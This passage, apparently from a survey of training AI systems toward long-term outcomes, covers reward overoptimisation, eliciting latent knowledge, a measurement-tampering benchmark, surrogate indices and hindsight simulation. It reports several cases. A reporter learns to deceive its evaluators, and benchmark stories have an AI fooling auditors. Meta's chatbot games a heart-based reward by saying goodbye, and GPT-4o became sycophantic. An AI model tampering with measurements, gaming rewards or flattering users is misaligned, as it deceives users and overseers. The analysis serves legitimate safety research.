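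Gao and colleagues did not find an equally clean rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one based on a simple selection problem. Suppose that the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a developer has $M$ pairwise comparisons. Those comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and reveal nothing about the others. The best of $m$ normal draws is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, so the data can't support a much larger gain than that, however cleverly the developer uses them. A limit $K$ on the divergence creates a similar ceiling. Together they give

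$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that comes within a constant factor of this ceiling.

Because of the logarithm, the cap on the gain rises very slowly with more data. If $p=1$, 1,000 comparisons cap the gain at about 3.9 standard deviations, and doubling that cap would take roughly 8 trillion comparisons. Raising $K$ far above $\log(pM)$ doesn't raise the cap, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

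To test the rule, they had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. They then recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of its variation. Plain $\log M$ fit about as well for the smallest proxy, but the square root fit significantly better for the larger two when the labels had no noise.

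Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues used human raters in these experiments, so both measured how far one model's scores depart from another's. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one. Their theorem limits the gain but doesn't predict the fall. More importantly for distant goals, they found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer waiting four years for a result doesn't have. The rule that $K$ should grow with $\log(pM)$ could help set a limit in advance, but a developer would first have to estimate $p$ and a constant that the theory doesn't specify.

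### Measurement tampering and latent knowledge

Overoptimisation can happen even when the measurements are accurate. The recommender's revenue figure was correct, but the recommender went wrong because people cared about more than revenue. Measurement tampering makes the reading false. If the adviser sends its client a forged statement with a balance of 126.0, she can no longer learn anything about her money from it. Adding the omitted attributes to the proxy would have helped the recommender's users, but it wouldn't help this client, because the adviser could forge those records too.

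The standard thought experiment comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes a camera's images and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. People will rate these sequences equally if the forecast images are identical. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on adding sensors forever.

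"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a solution inside the predictor. To forecast correctly that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has taken it, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. That information is latent, meaning that the model contains it but the forecast image does not show it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report such information when asked. The client has the same problem if her outcome predictor learns from account statements. The predictor could correctly forecast a statement of 126.0 for plan A while representing internally that the fund is a Ponzi scheme, so she would want to ask it whether the money is really there.

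A natural first attempt is to add a second output, called a reporter, to the predictor and train it to answer questions. People supply the correct answers for simple scenes where they can tell what happened. The developers hope that the reporter will also be right about scenes too complicated for anyone to follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among those points and answers "in the vault" or "out of the country". The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the images and gives that answer. Both give the same answers in the simple scenes, so the training data can't distinguish them. After tampering that no person could detect, the direct translator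 would report the theft, while the human simulator would report that the diamond is safe.

Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse. If people misjudge even a few of the simple scenes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues offer this as a counterexample and don't estimate how often it would occur. They want a training strategy that works in the worst case, so they reject a strategy if they find one plausible way it could fail. Their test case also assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of probabilistic dependence, and they acknowledge that real models are messier. A trained reporter might turn out to be a direct translator most of the time, but people could not confirm this from the training score.

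### A benchmark for detecting tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing how well tampering can be detected. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true label that the detector never sees in training. The trusted part of each dataset contains only cases simple enough to rule out tampering, so the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted part, some examples are "fake positives," where every measurement indicates a good outcome but the actual outcome is bad. The detector has to separate these from real positives. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

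One dataset recreates the diamond in short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond object in a vault, runs several actions by a "protector" and a "robber," and then takes three measurements: the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond." In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but a rock of equal hardness remains in the vault, and the protector has rewritten the other two measurements so that they always indicate a diamond. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake, so the diamond is missing in a fifth of those with perfect measurements.

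Another dataset is closer to the financial adviser case. GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline, and in some of them the system plans to fool the auditors instead. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records. GPT-4 also judged whether the money would really be in the account, and the dataset treats its answer as the truth. Of the 3,825 training stories, 16% are real positives and 13% are fake positives.

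A model trained on the true labels can easily detect the missing diamonds. Without those labels, a detector can learn to predict whether all the measurements look good, which works perfectly on the trusted examples but fails on the fake positives. This is the same error the human simulator makes, but here researchers can count how often it happens. Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but none that reached the maximum performance.

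The results may not transfer directly to a system that learned to tamper on its own. Roger and colleagues created the discrepancies with handwritten code templates and prompted stories, rather than by training a model to produce them. A system trained to raise a measurement might use methods very different from those in the datasets.

### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year toward either a solution or a clear account of the difficulty. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) pursue the second aim in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turning the informal counterexample into a theorem. They model training as a graph of causes and effects that includes the world, the agent's answer, an evaluator's judgement and the reward. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most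 probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world.

Honesty and truthfulness can differ. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report gives an honest answer that is false. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to identify the right answer, honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding correct answers therefore also rewards honesty when evaluators can check the truth. This doesn't work for questions they can't check, and proper scoring rules don't help, because they require someone to observe the outcome eventually.

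If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, the agent must repeat them to earn the highest possible reward. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that does this an evaluation simulator, which extends the human simulator to any kind of evaluator. Clients' verdicts at the end of year three would contain such a mistake. The clients are pleased with plan A for a predictable reason, so an agent that learned to match their verdicts perfectly would approve of it too. Unpredictable mistakes do less harm because the agent can't learn to imitate them, so its best guess at the truth may still be its best answer.

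The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. For example, an engineer might label every training program correctly as working or broken, but would miss a subtle bug planted by an expert. An agent that gives the correct label and an agent that gives the engineer's label (an evaluation simulator) earn identical rewards on all the training programs and differ only on the program with the planted bug. If the training procedure doesn't favour any one of the agents that earn the maximum reward, it may produce the evaluation simulator. Feedback that depends only on an agent's behaviour therefore can't guarantee honesty, even if all of it is correct.

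The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. The theorem shows only that a dishonest agent is possible, so it is consistent with a training method that produces an honest agent 99 times in 100. The model also simplifies real systems by assuming that every question is about the value of a variable, and that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. Dropping these assumptions would probably make the problem harder, since an agent whose concepts don't match human ones may have no clear way to give an honest answer. Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to systems that only answer questions and never act, including the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and others proposed in 2025.

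Developers still have several ways around the theorem. They could improve their instruments until the evaluator no longer makes mistakes in any situation that matters, though Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever be observable. They could also favour the direct translator when two reporters fit the data equally well, perhaps by penalising the extra computation needed to simulate a person. Christiano and colleagues found counterexamples to a range of such penalties, but a method that fails in a worst case may still work in practice. Finally, developers could examine the model's internal computation and base the feedback partly on what it represents. The theorem doesn't apply to such training, because the reward would no longer depend on behaviour alone. Friedl and colleagues leave these methods to future work.

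## Early indicators that stand in for late outcomes

Inspecting a model's internal computation might expose a fraud the model has already detected, but it doesn't shorten the wait for an outcome years away. To train on such an outcome now, developers have to estimate it from something they can observe early. Researchers in medicine and economics have long done the same. They judge a cancer drug by tumour size before they know how long patients live, and a change in class size by test scores before the pupils have jobs. Much of the evidence on when this works comes from their fields.

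### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early indicators into a single forecast of the late outcome, called the surrogate index. The method needs two datasets. An older dataset contains the indicators and the late outcome, but not who received the intervention. A newer one, from an experiment, contains the indicators and who received the intervention, but is too recent to include the late outcome.

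*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) illustrates the method with a cash grant to parents of eight-year-olds. Researchers want to know whether the grant helps the children finish high school, but they have data only up to age ten. Using old records that follow other children to eighteen, they fit an equation that predicts graduation from school enrolment, test scores and height at ten. They use this equation to forecast graduation for every child in the experiment, then compare the average forecast for children whose parents got the grant with the average for the rest. The difference is an estimate of the grant's effect on graduation, available eight years before the children turn eighteen.

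In symbols, let $S$ be the early indicators, $X$ the background characteristics (such as the parents' education) and $Y$ the late outcome. The index is the average late outcome in the old data among people with given indicators and background:

$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid S=s,\;X=x\,]$$

In a randomised experiment, the estimated effect is the average of $\mu$ in the treated group minus its average in the control group. If the fitted equation is linear, this equals the sum of the intervention's effects on the indicators, each multiplied by that indicator's coefficient. Suppose that in the old records, each extra point on the test goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and being enrolled at ten goes with a rate 20 percentage points higher. If the grant raises scores by 4 points and enrolment by 5 percentage points, the estimated effect on graduation is $4\times0.5+0.05\times20=3$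 percentage points. Researchers estimate each indicator's weight from the old data instead of choosing it themselves.

The estimate equals the true effect under three assumptions. The first, unconfoundedness, is that people with the same background characteristics are in the treated or the control group for reasons unrelated to how they would have fared. Random assignment guarantees this. The second is surrogacy, which Ross Prentice proposed for clinical trials in 1989. With $W$ marking who received the intervention, it requires

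$$W\perp Y\mid S,X$$

Surrogacy means that people with the same indicators and background have the same distribution of late outcomes whether or not they received the intervention. The intervention must therefore affect the outcome only through the indicators, and nothing unrecorded can influence both the indicators and the outcome. The third assumption, comparability, is that indicators and background are related to late outcomes in the same way in the old data and the new experiment.

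Surrogacy is hard to defend, and it can't be tested with the data the method is designed for. Testing it would require comparing the late outcomes of treated and untreated people who had the same indicators, but the experiment has no late outcomes yet and the old data don't record the treatment. Athey and colleagues prove that these two datasets can't contradict the three assumptions, even when all three are taken together.

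### When the index gets the sign wrong

Suppose an intervention raises an indicator by 2, and each unit of the indicator adds 1 to the late outcome. The intervention also lowers the outcome by 3 through a route that bypasses the indicator. The effect estimated from the indicator alone is $2\times1=+2$, but the true effect is $2-3=-1$. A larger experiment would make this estimate more precise without revealing the error.

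Using the index to choose between interventions makes the problem worse. Suppose a second intervention raises the indicator by 1 and has no other effect, so the index correctly values it at +1. A developer who picks the intervention with the higher index value will still choose the harmful one. If the harmful intervention's effects grow in proportion to its strength, doubling its strength raises the index to +4 and lowers the true effect to −2. Training a policy to raise the index would push the policy further in the same direction.

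Adding an indicator can correct the estimate. Suppose the harm passes through a second quantity worth 2 per unit, and the intervention lowers that quantity by 1.5. Including it lowers the index by 3, to −1. Athey and colleagues recommend using several indicators partly for this reason. In one of their examples, the old data come from informative advertisements, where people who clicked were also more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets many clicks without making anyone want the product, so an estimate based on clicks alone is too high. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error, because it better reflects their interest. This requires someone to have thought of the second indicator and to have old data on it.

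Even when the whole effect passes through the indicator, the estimate can have the wrong sign if something else influences both the indicator and the outcome. Suppose people with more free time watch a streaming service more and also keep their subscriptions longer. In the old data, each extra weekly hour of viewing goes with 2 more months of subscription. The free time that goes with that hour adds 3 months, while the viewing itself shortens the subscription by 1 month because people tire of the service. If a change gets everyone to watch an extra hour a week, the estimated effect is +2 months, but the true effect is −1. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) discusses this kind of reversal, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. That paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) both propose versions of the surrogate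 index for data with hidden common causes.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known real case involves heart patients. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and leave it prone to extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. So it seemed that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would prevent sudden deaths. The number of extra beats was an attractive early indicator because doctors could measure it on a heart monitor within days and had a plausible mechanism linking it to survival.

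The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this reasoning in 1987. It enrolled 1,498 patients between six days and two years after a heart attack, all with at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. They stopped early, after following patients for an average of ten months. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, patients on the drugs had 3.6 times the risk of dying from a disturbed heart rhythm (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times the risk of dying from any cause (1.6 to 4.5) of those on the placebo.

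*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, as doctors had expected. It also reports that arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about equally frequent in both groups but were more often fatal in patients on the drugs. As in the numerical example, the drugs improved the indicator but lowered survival by another route. A follow-up trial of a third drug, ethmozine, ended in 1992, also because of higher mortality.

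Extra heartbeats may well have predicted death among patients who took no drug. Only a trial that counted deaths could show that this link did not hold for patients taking these drugs. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then made their own comparability error by extending the result from high-risk heart-attack patients to people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

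### Checking an index against outcomes that have since arrived

Researchers can check an index by taking an old experiment, hiding its late outcomes and trying to recover them from the early data. Athey and colleagues did this with a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, in the late 1980s. The experiment had 4,405 people in the treated group and 1,040 in the control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. They used 13,725 people from three other Californian sites as the old data, ignoring which of them had received training.

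The table compares the index with a simpler method, which uses the average effect so far as the estimate for all nine years. All effects are in percentage points.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so for years the simple average overstated the long-term effect. The index came close to the nine-year result with six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data. Its standard error was also 35% smaller, because the forecasts leave out much of the random variation in people's actual careers.

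The success depended on assumptions that a real user, without the long-run data, could not have tested. Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could test surrogacy. Six quarters of indicators passed, but comparability between Riverside and the other sites failed a similar test. They also calculated that the effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points without assuming surrogacy, and from −7.6 to +19.4 without assuming comparability. Nobody could have known in 1990 that six quarters would be enough and that one quarter, which gave an estimate of 1.1, would not. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indexes that have matched long-run results in past studies, so that the next job-training programme can use one.

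Bernard and colleagues tested the index more broadly and got worse results. They used nine randomised trials from developing countries, which covered cash grants, psychotherapy, deworming and other programmes and measured outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment. They fitted the index on each trial's own control group, which should make comparability easy to satisfy. On average, the estimates were still little more than half of the true effect. Five ways of fitting the index, from a regression on one indicator to machine learning, all underestimated the effect. The most likely reason is that the surveys missed some of the routes by which the programmes helped people.

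Bernard and colleagues did not find that the error depended on how accurately the index predicted late outcomes in the old data. So a developer can't treat a good fit to past records as evidence that the index will accurately predict a new intervention's effect on late outcomes. Bernard and colleagues suggest reading the estimates as a reasonable lower bound. That is sensible for programmes whose unmeasured effects are mostly good, but not for cases like the heart drugs, which had an unmeasured effect that killed people.

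### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

Online platforms can check indexes much more often, since the larger ones run thousands of experiments a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, which compared 1,098 variants with the existing service. Their late outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days, and their indicators were the same measure on each of the first 14 days. They fitted a linear index on users' records from before the test or on data from a similar test, then checked whether it led to the same conclusion as the 63-day average.

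The index's conclusions agreed with the 63-day results about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, the share of 63-day results that showed no statistically significant effect. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. The index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases, which implies disagreement in at least 7.5% of cases, rather than about 5%.

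Launch decisions are more informative. Zhang and colleagues assumed that Netflix would launch any variant with a significant positive effect. Of the variants that qualified for launch on the index, 79% also qualified on the 63-day result, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. Of the variants that qualified on the 63-day result, 65% also qualified on the index. To make up for the rest, Netflix would have to run about 53% more tests, which is feasible when each test takes two weeks instead of two months.

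These results cover a short horizon, and the indicator is a favourable one because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average they are supposed to predict. In longer experiments, some early effects have reversed. *Evaluating for the long term* describes an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a group of users. After a month, these users saw around 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than others. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

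Most of the industry experts behind *Evaluating for the long term* consider such reversals rare, and think published accounts overstate them because reversals make better stories. They also acknowledge that the evidence is incomplete, because platforms usually end experiments that start badly and so seldom learn whether a poor early result would have turned into a good late one.

Validation can also estimate how a decision rule would affect long-term outcomes. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) estimates how Netflix's main long-term metric would have changed if the company had used different early metrics to decide which changes to launch. On 123 past tests, a new weighted combination of metrics compared favourably with the existing one. Netflix adopted the new combination and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

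Choosing among finished variants puts far less optimization pressure on an index than training a policy to raise it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to training by using an index that estimates 18-month revenue to learn a policy for targeting customers. Policies learned from one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on the status quo. The policy learned from the index performed similarly to one learned from actual 18-month revenue, though *Evaluating for the long term* cautions that this comparison had little statistical power.

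### Value functions in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already contain something very like a surrogate index. A value function estimates the total reward still to come from a given state:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;\middle|\;s_t=s\right]$$

The index predicts a late outcome from early indicators, just as the value function predicts later rewards from the current state. A chess program receives its real reward only when the game ends, but it can learn from past games that a player with an extra rook usually wins. It can then favour moves that lead to such positions long before checkmate.

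A common way to learn a value function is temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimate after every step. If the system moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the algorithm computes

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

$\delta$ is the new forecast, including the reward just received, minus the old forecast, $V(s)$. If $\delta$ is positive, the step went better than expected, so the algorithm raises $V(s)$ and, in many versions, makes the action just taken more likely.

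Suppose the financial adviser's only reward is the client's balance at the end of year four, without discounting. Its value function, trained on an archive of honest funds, predicts an average final balance of 117 for a new account and 130 for an account showing 108 after one year. When plan A shows 108 after one year, $\delta=130-117=+13$, so training makes the adviser more likely to choose plan A. This update happens three years before the 60% loss. Surrogacy fails because the state includes the balance but not whether the fund is honest. Comparability fails because the archive contains no frauds. The predictions also depend on the policy that produced the data, so they can go out of date as training changes that policy.

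In a game or a simulator, further training tends to correct such errors. The system eventually reaches year four, where $\delta$ is strongly negative, and over many repetitions this lowers the estimated value of the original choice. For a real adviser, each repetition would take four years.

An advantage of a correct value function over a reward for early progress is that it would credit the system in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's three-state example only once for reaching the intermediate state, because staying there doesn't raise the forecast further. The same approach could work with an early indicator if developers rewarded the adviser for changes in the forecast of the client's final wealth, instead of rewarding a good indicator again every month.

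### Love reactions at Meta

The buttons that users press give AI companies a ready supply of early indicators. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training Meta's chatbot on Love reactions, the hearts that users can attach to answers. They wanted a signal of lasting satisfaction that was common enough to train on, though only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart.

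To justify the choice, they examined which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of first-day answers that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up reactions went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down reactions with 7% lower odds. The comparison controlled for some differences between users, such as the number of prompts on the first day, but it was not an experiment. The hidden-cause problem therefore applies here too, since people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

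Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not directly optimised for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. They next used the score as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on real users.

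| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and began to end conversations for no reason. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant chat. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's errors, much as in the overoptimisation experiments.

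The evidence for an increase in hearts is strong for the aggressive version but weaker for the moderate one, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues assigned users to versions at random but treated every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

It is much less clear whether the extra hearts meant more satisfied users. A 28% increase on a rate of 0.1% is only 0.028 percentage points, while the 8% difference in the odds of staying was associated with a 10-point difference in the rate. Multiplying the effect by the coefficient, as the surrogate index does, gives an increase of about 0.02% in the odds. Even this estimate assumes that the link between hearts and retention is causal and survives training, and the chatbot's repeated goodbyes are some reason to doubt that.

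### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

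OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings were supposed to indicate whether an answer had served the user well. OpenAI still considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

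*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, which was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, someone who asks whether to quit her job may enjoy hearing that her plan is brilliant and rate the answer immediately, but the consequences come months later and no rating captures them.

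The checks before release shared this weakness. In OpenAI's tests, a small group of users seemed to like the new model, based on their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Other evaluations generally looked good too, but no evaluation required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. A test that measures roughly the same early reactions that training has raised can show that training raised them, but not whether they still predict good outcomes.

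It is unclear how much of the damage came from the ratings. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and the use of fresher data, and OpenAI gave only an early assessment and published no experiment that separated their effects. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over bad behaviour even when user tests looked good, but it did not promise to stop using the ratings.

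### Return visits and practice in 2026

A return visit seems a better signal than a heart or a thumbs-up, since people are unlikely to keep using a service that fails them. *Evaluating for the long term* describes an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. Users put more effort into refining their queries, and the higher query count could have been mistaken for engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

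Early indicators are harder to use as a reward. Han and colleagues list a visit the next day among the possible signals, but caution that long-term signals such as retention, and signals that don't depend on particular answers, are much harder to model. Whether someone returns next week may depend on fifty answers and on how busy she is, so her return gives little information about which answer mattered. A return visit is also ambiguous. The adviser's client might log in every day because she finds the advice useful or because she is worried about her money.

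*Evaluating for the long term* (August 2026) gives the fullest recent account of how platforms handle these signals. Its standard problem is to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect daily active users six months later, using seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits. The experts suggest that chatbots may pose a similar problem when a company changes the model or its standing instructions. They often find it hard to improve on the simplest indicator, the short-run effect on the same metric. They also distrust elaborate indexes, because managers need to know why a number changed. Where possible, they prefer indexes learned from past experiments to ones learned from ordinary user records, but few platforms have run enough long experiments for this.

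These practices concern decisions about which changes to launch, and an index that works for those decisions may stop predicting the late outcome when it is used as a training reward. One expert gave the example of a platform whose past experiments show that engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60. A team could raise day-7 engagement by sending every user a notification every seven days, but this would break the correlation. A policy trained to raise day-7 engagement could find the same trick by trial and error, without a person having to think of it.

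## Human judgement in hindsight as a training target

Login records can't show whether a client who checks her account every day is pleased or worried, but she could explain if someone asked her. At the end of year four, after plan A has lost 60%, she could also judge in hindsight how well the adviser served her. Developers who train on such judgements don't have to guess which indicators matter to her. They rely on her to recognise a good result, which should be easier than predicting one.

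### Waiting, simulating and predicting

The simplest way to get a hindsight judgement is to wait for the real consequences. The developers record the adviser's recommendation, ask the client for a rating once the results are in, and train on her answer. They don't have to model the consequences, but they have to wait as long as they would for the account balance. They also have to find the clients again. Some will ignore the survey, and those who left after losing money may be the least likely to reply.

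With simulation, raters can judge advice in hindsight without waiting for its real outcome. A model generates what might follow from the advice, and a rater judges the simulated result as if it had happened. The rater can be the client, a paid stand-in or another AI system. Raters no longer have to imagine what the advice will lead to, but their ratings can only be as good as the simulation.

Developers can also train a model to predict what people would say later. If $x$ describes a client's circumstances, $a$ is the plan she followed and $h$ is her rating four years on, they fit

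$$g(x,a)\approx\mathbb{E}[\,h\mid x,a\,]$$

to an archive of past clients. This is an outcome predictor whose outcome happens to be a rating. If earlier clients of plan A gave it an average of 2 out of 10 after the loss, $g$ gives a new client of plan A about 2 on the day she signs up. It is also a reward model, except that it learned from late ratings instead of immediate ones. Developers can combine it with simulation by having raters judge simulated results and training $g$ on their ratings.

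Two methods with "hindsight" in their names get more training data from a system's past outputs. Hindsight Experience Replay, from 2017, relabels failed attempts in reinforcement learning. If a robot arm was supposed to push a puck to one spot and pushed it to another, the algorithm stores the attempt as a successful push to the second spot. Chain of Hindsight, from 2023, trains a language model on pairs of its past answers labelled in words as better and worse, then asks it for the better kind. Neither method requires anyone to find out what happened to a person who acted on an answer, so a Chain of Hindsight label can be as short-sighted as any other rating.

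### Foresight value and hindsight value

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Findings of ACL*, July 2026) developed the simulated form into a training method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. The paper starts from a problem with RLHF, in which a rater has to forecast how a conversation will turn out for her just after it has shaped her expectations. Training therefore rewards a chatbot for raising those expectations, whether or not it improves her results.

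Their formulas separate her expectations from her results. Suppose the conversation ends at step $k$, and the user then acts for $N$ further steps. Her utility is

$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t;\theta)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is her own action and $\theta$ stands for her preferences. What she does depends on her state of mind $z$ after the conversation. Let $\bar U(s,z)$ be the average utility that follows when the world is in state $s$ and she is in state of mind $z$. The foresight value averages this over $b(s\mid z)$, her own beliefs about the world:

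$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[\bar U(s,z)\big]$$

The hindsight value averages it over the beliefs $P_W$ of a separate world model, which is the simulator:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\big[\bar U(s,z)\big]$$

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable set is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. A chatbot assures her that a cheap set is 8K, leaving her 95% sure of it, so her foresight value for buying it is $0.95-0.05=0.90$. If a simulator gives the set a 10% chance of being 8K, the hindsight value is $0.10-0.90=-0.80$. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by sounding more certain, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value of the same purchase. Both formulas still contain $z$ because what the chatbot says should affect what she buys.

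Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight gets closer to the truth as it covers more time. If rewards at each step vary within a range of width $R$, then judging two policies on $N$ steps gives a difference in utility within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}\,R$$

of the difference over an unlimited future. The error shrinks exponentially, but slowly when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With yearly steps and a discount factor of 0.95, four years of hindsight leave a possible error of 15.5 times $R$, and it takes 58 years to bring the error below $R$. This is a worst case, and most decisions don't have their largest effects after half a century. But the theorem gives little comfort to a developer who can simulate only the near future, and it says nothing about errors in the simulation itself.

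### A shop with three televisions

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise shoppers, recommend restaurants and help people choose online courses. Each setting has ten categories, such as televisions and laptops in the shop. The customer sees three options and has one absolute requirement. Each option has a price and eight features, and the chatbot's product table lists each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The customer can't see this table and has to ask the chatbot.

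Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played both the customer and the simulator. As the customer, it talked to the chatbot, reasoned step by step and bought one of the options or nothing. It then compared two chatbots and picked the one whose service was more satisfactory. In the RLHF version, it made this comparison straight after the conversation. In the hindsight version, it first learned how the purchase had turned out. With "partial hindsight", it learned only about the item it had bought, while "oracle hindsight" revealed everything. Each setting produced 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. The chatbots being trained were the smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

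Liang and colleagues checked the results with a score they call true utility, which is not used in training. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys an item that fails her requirement scores −1. If the item meets the requirement, her score is the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price she paid.

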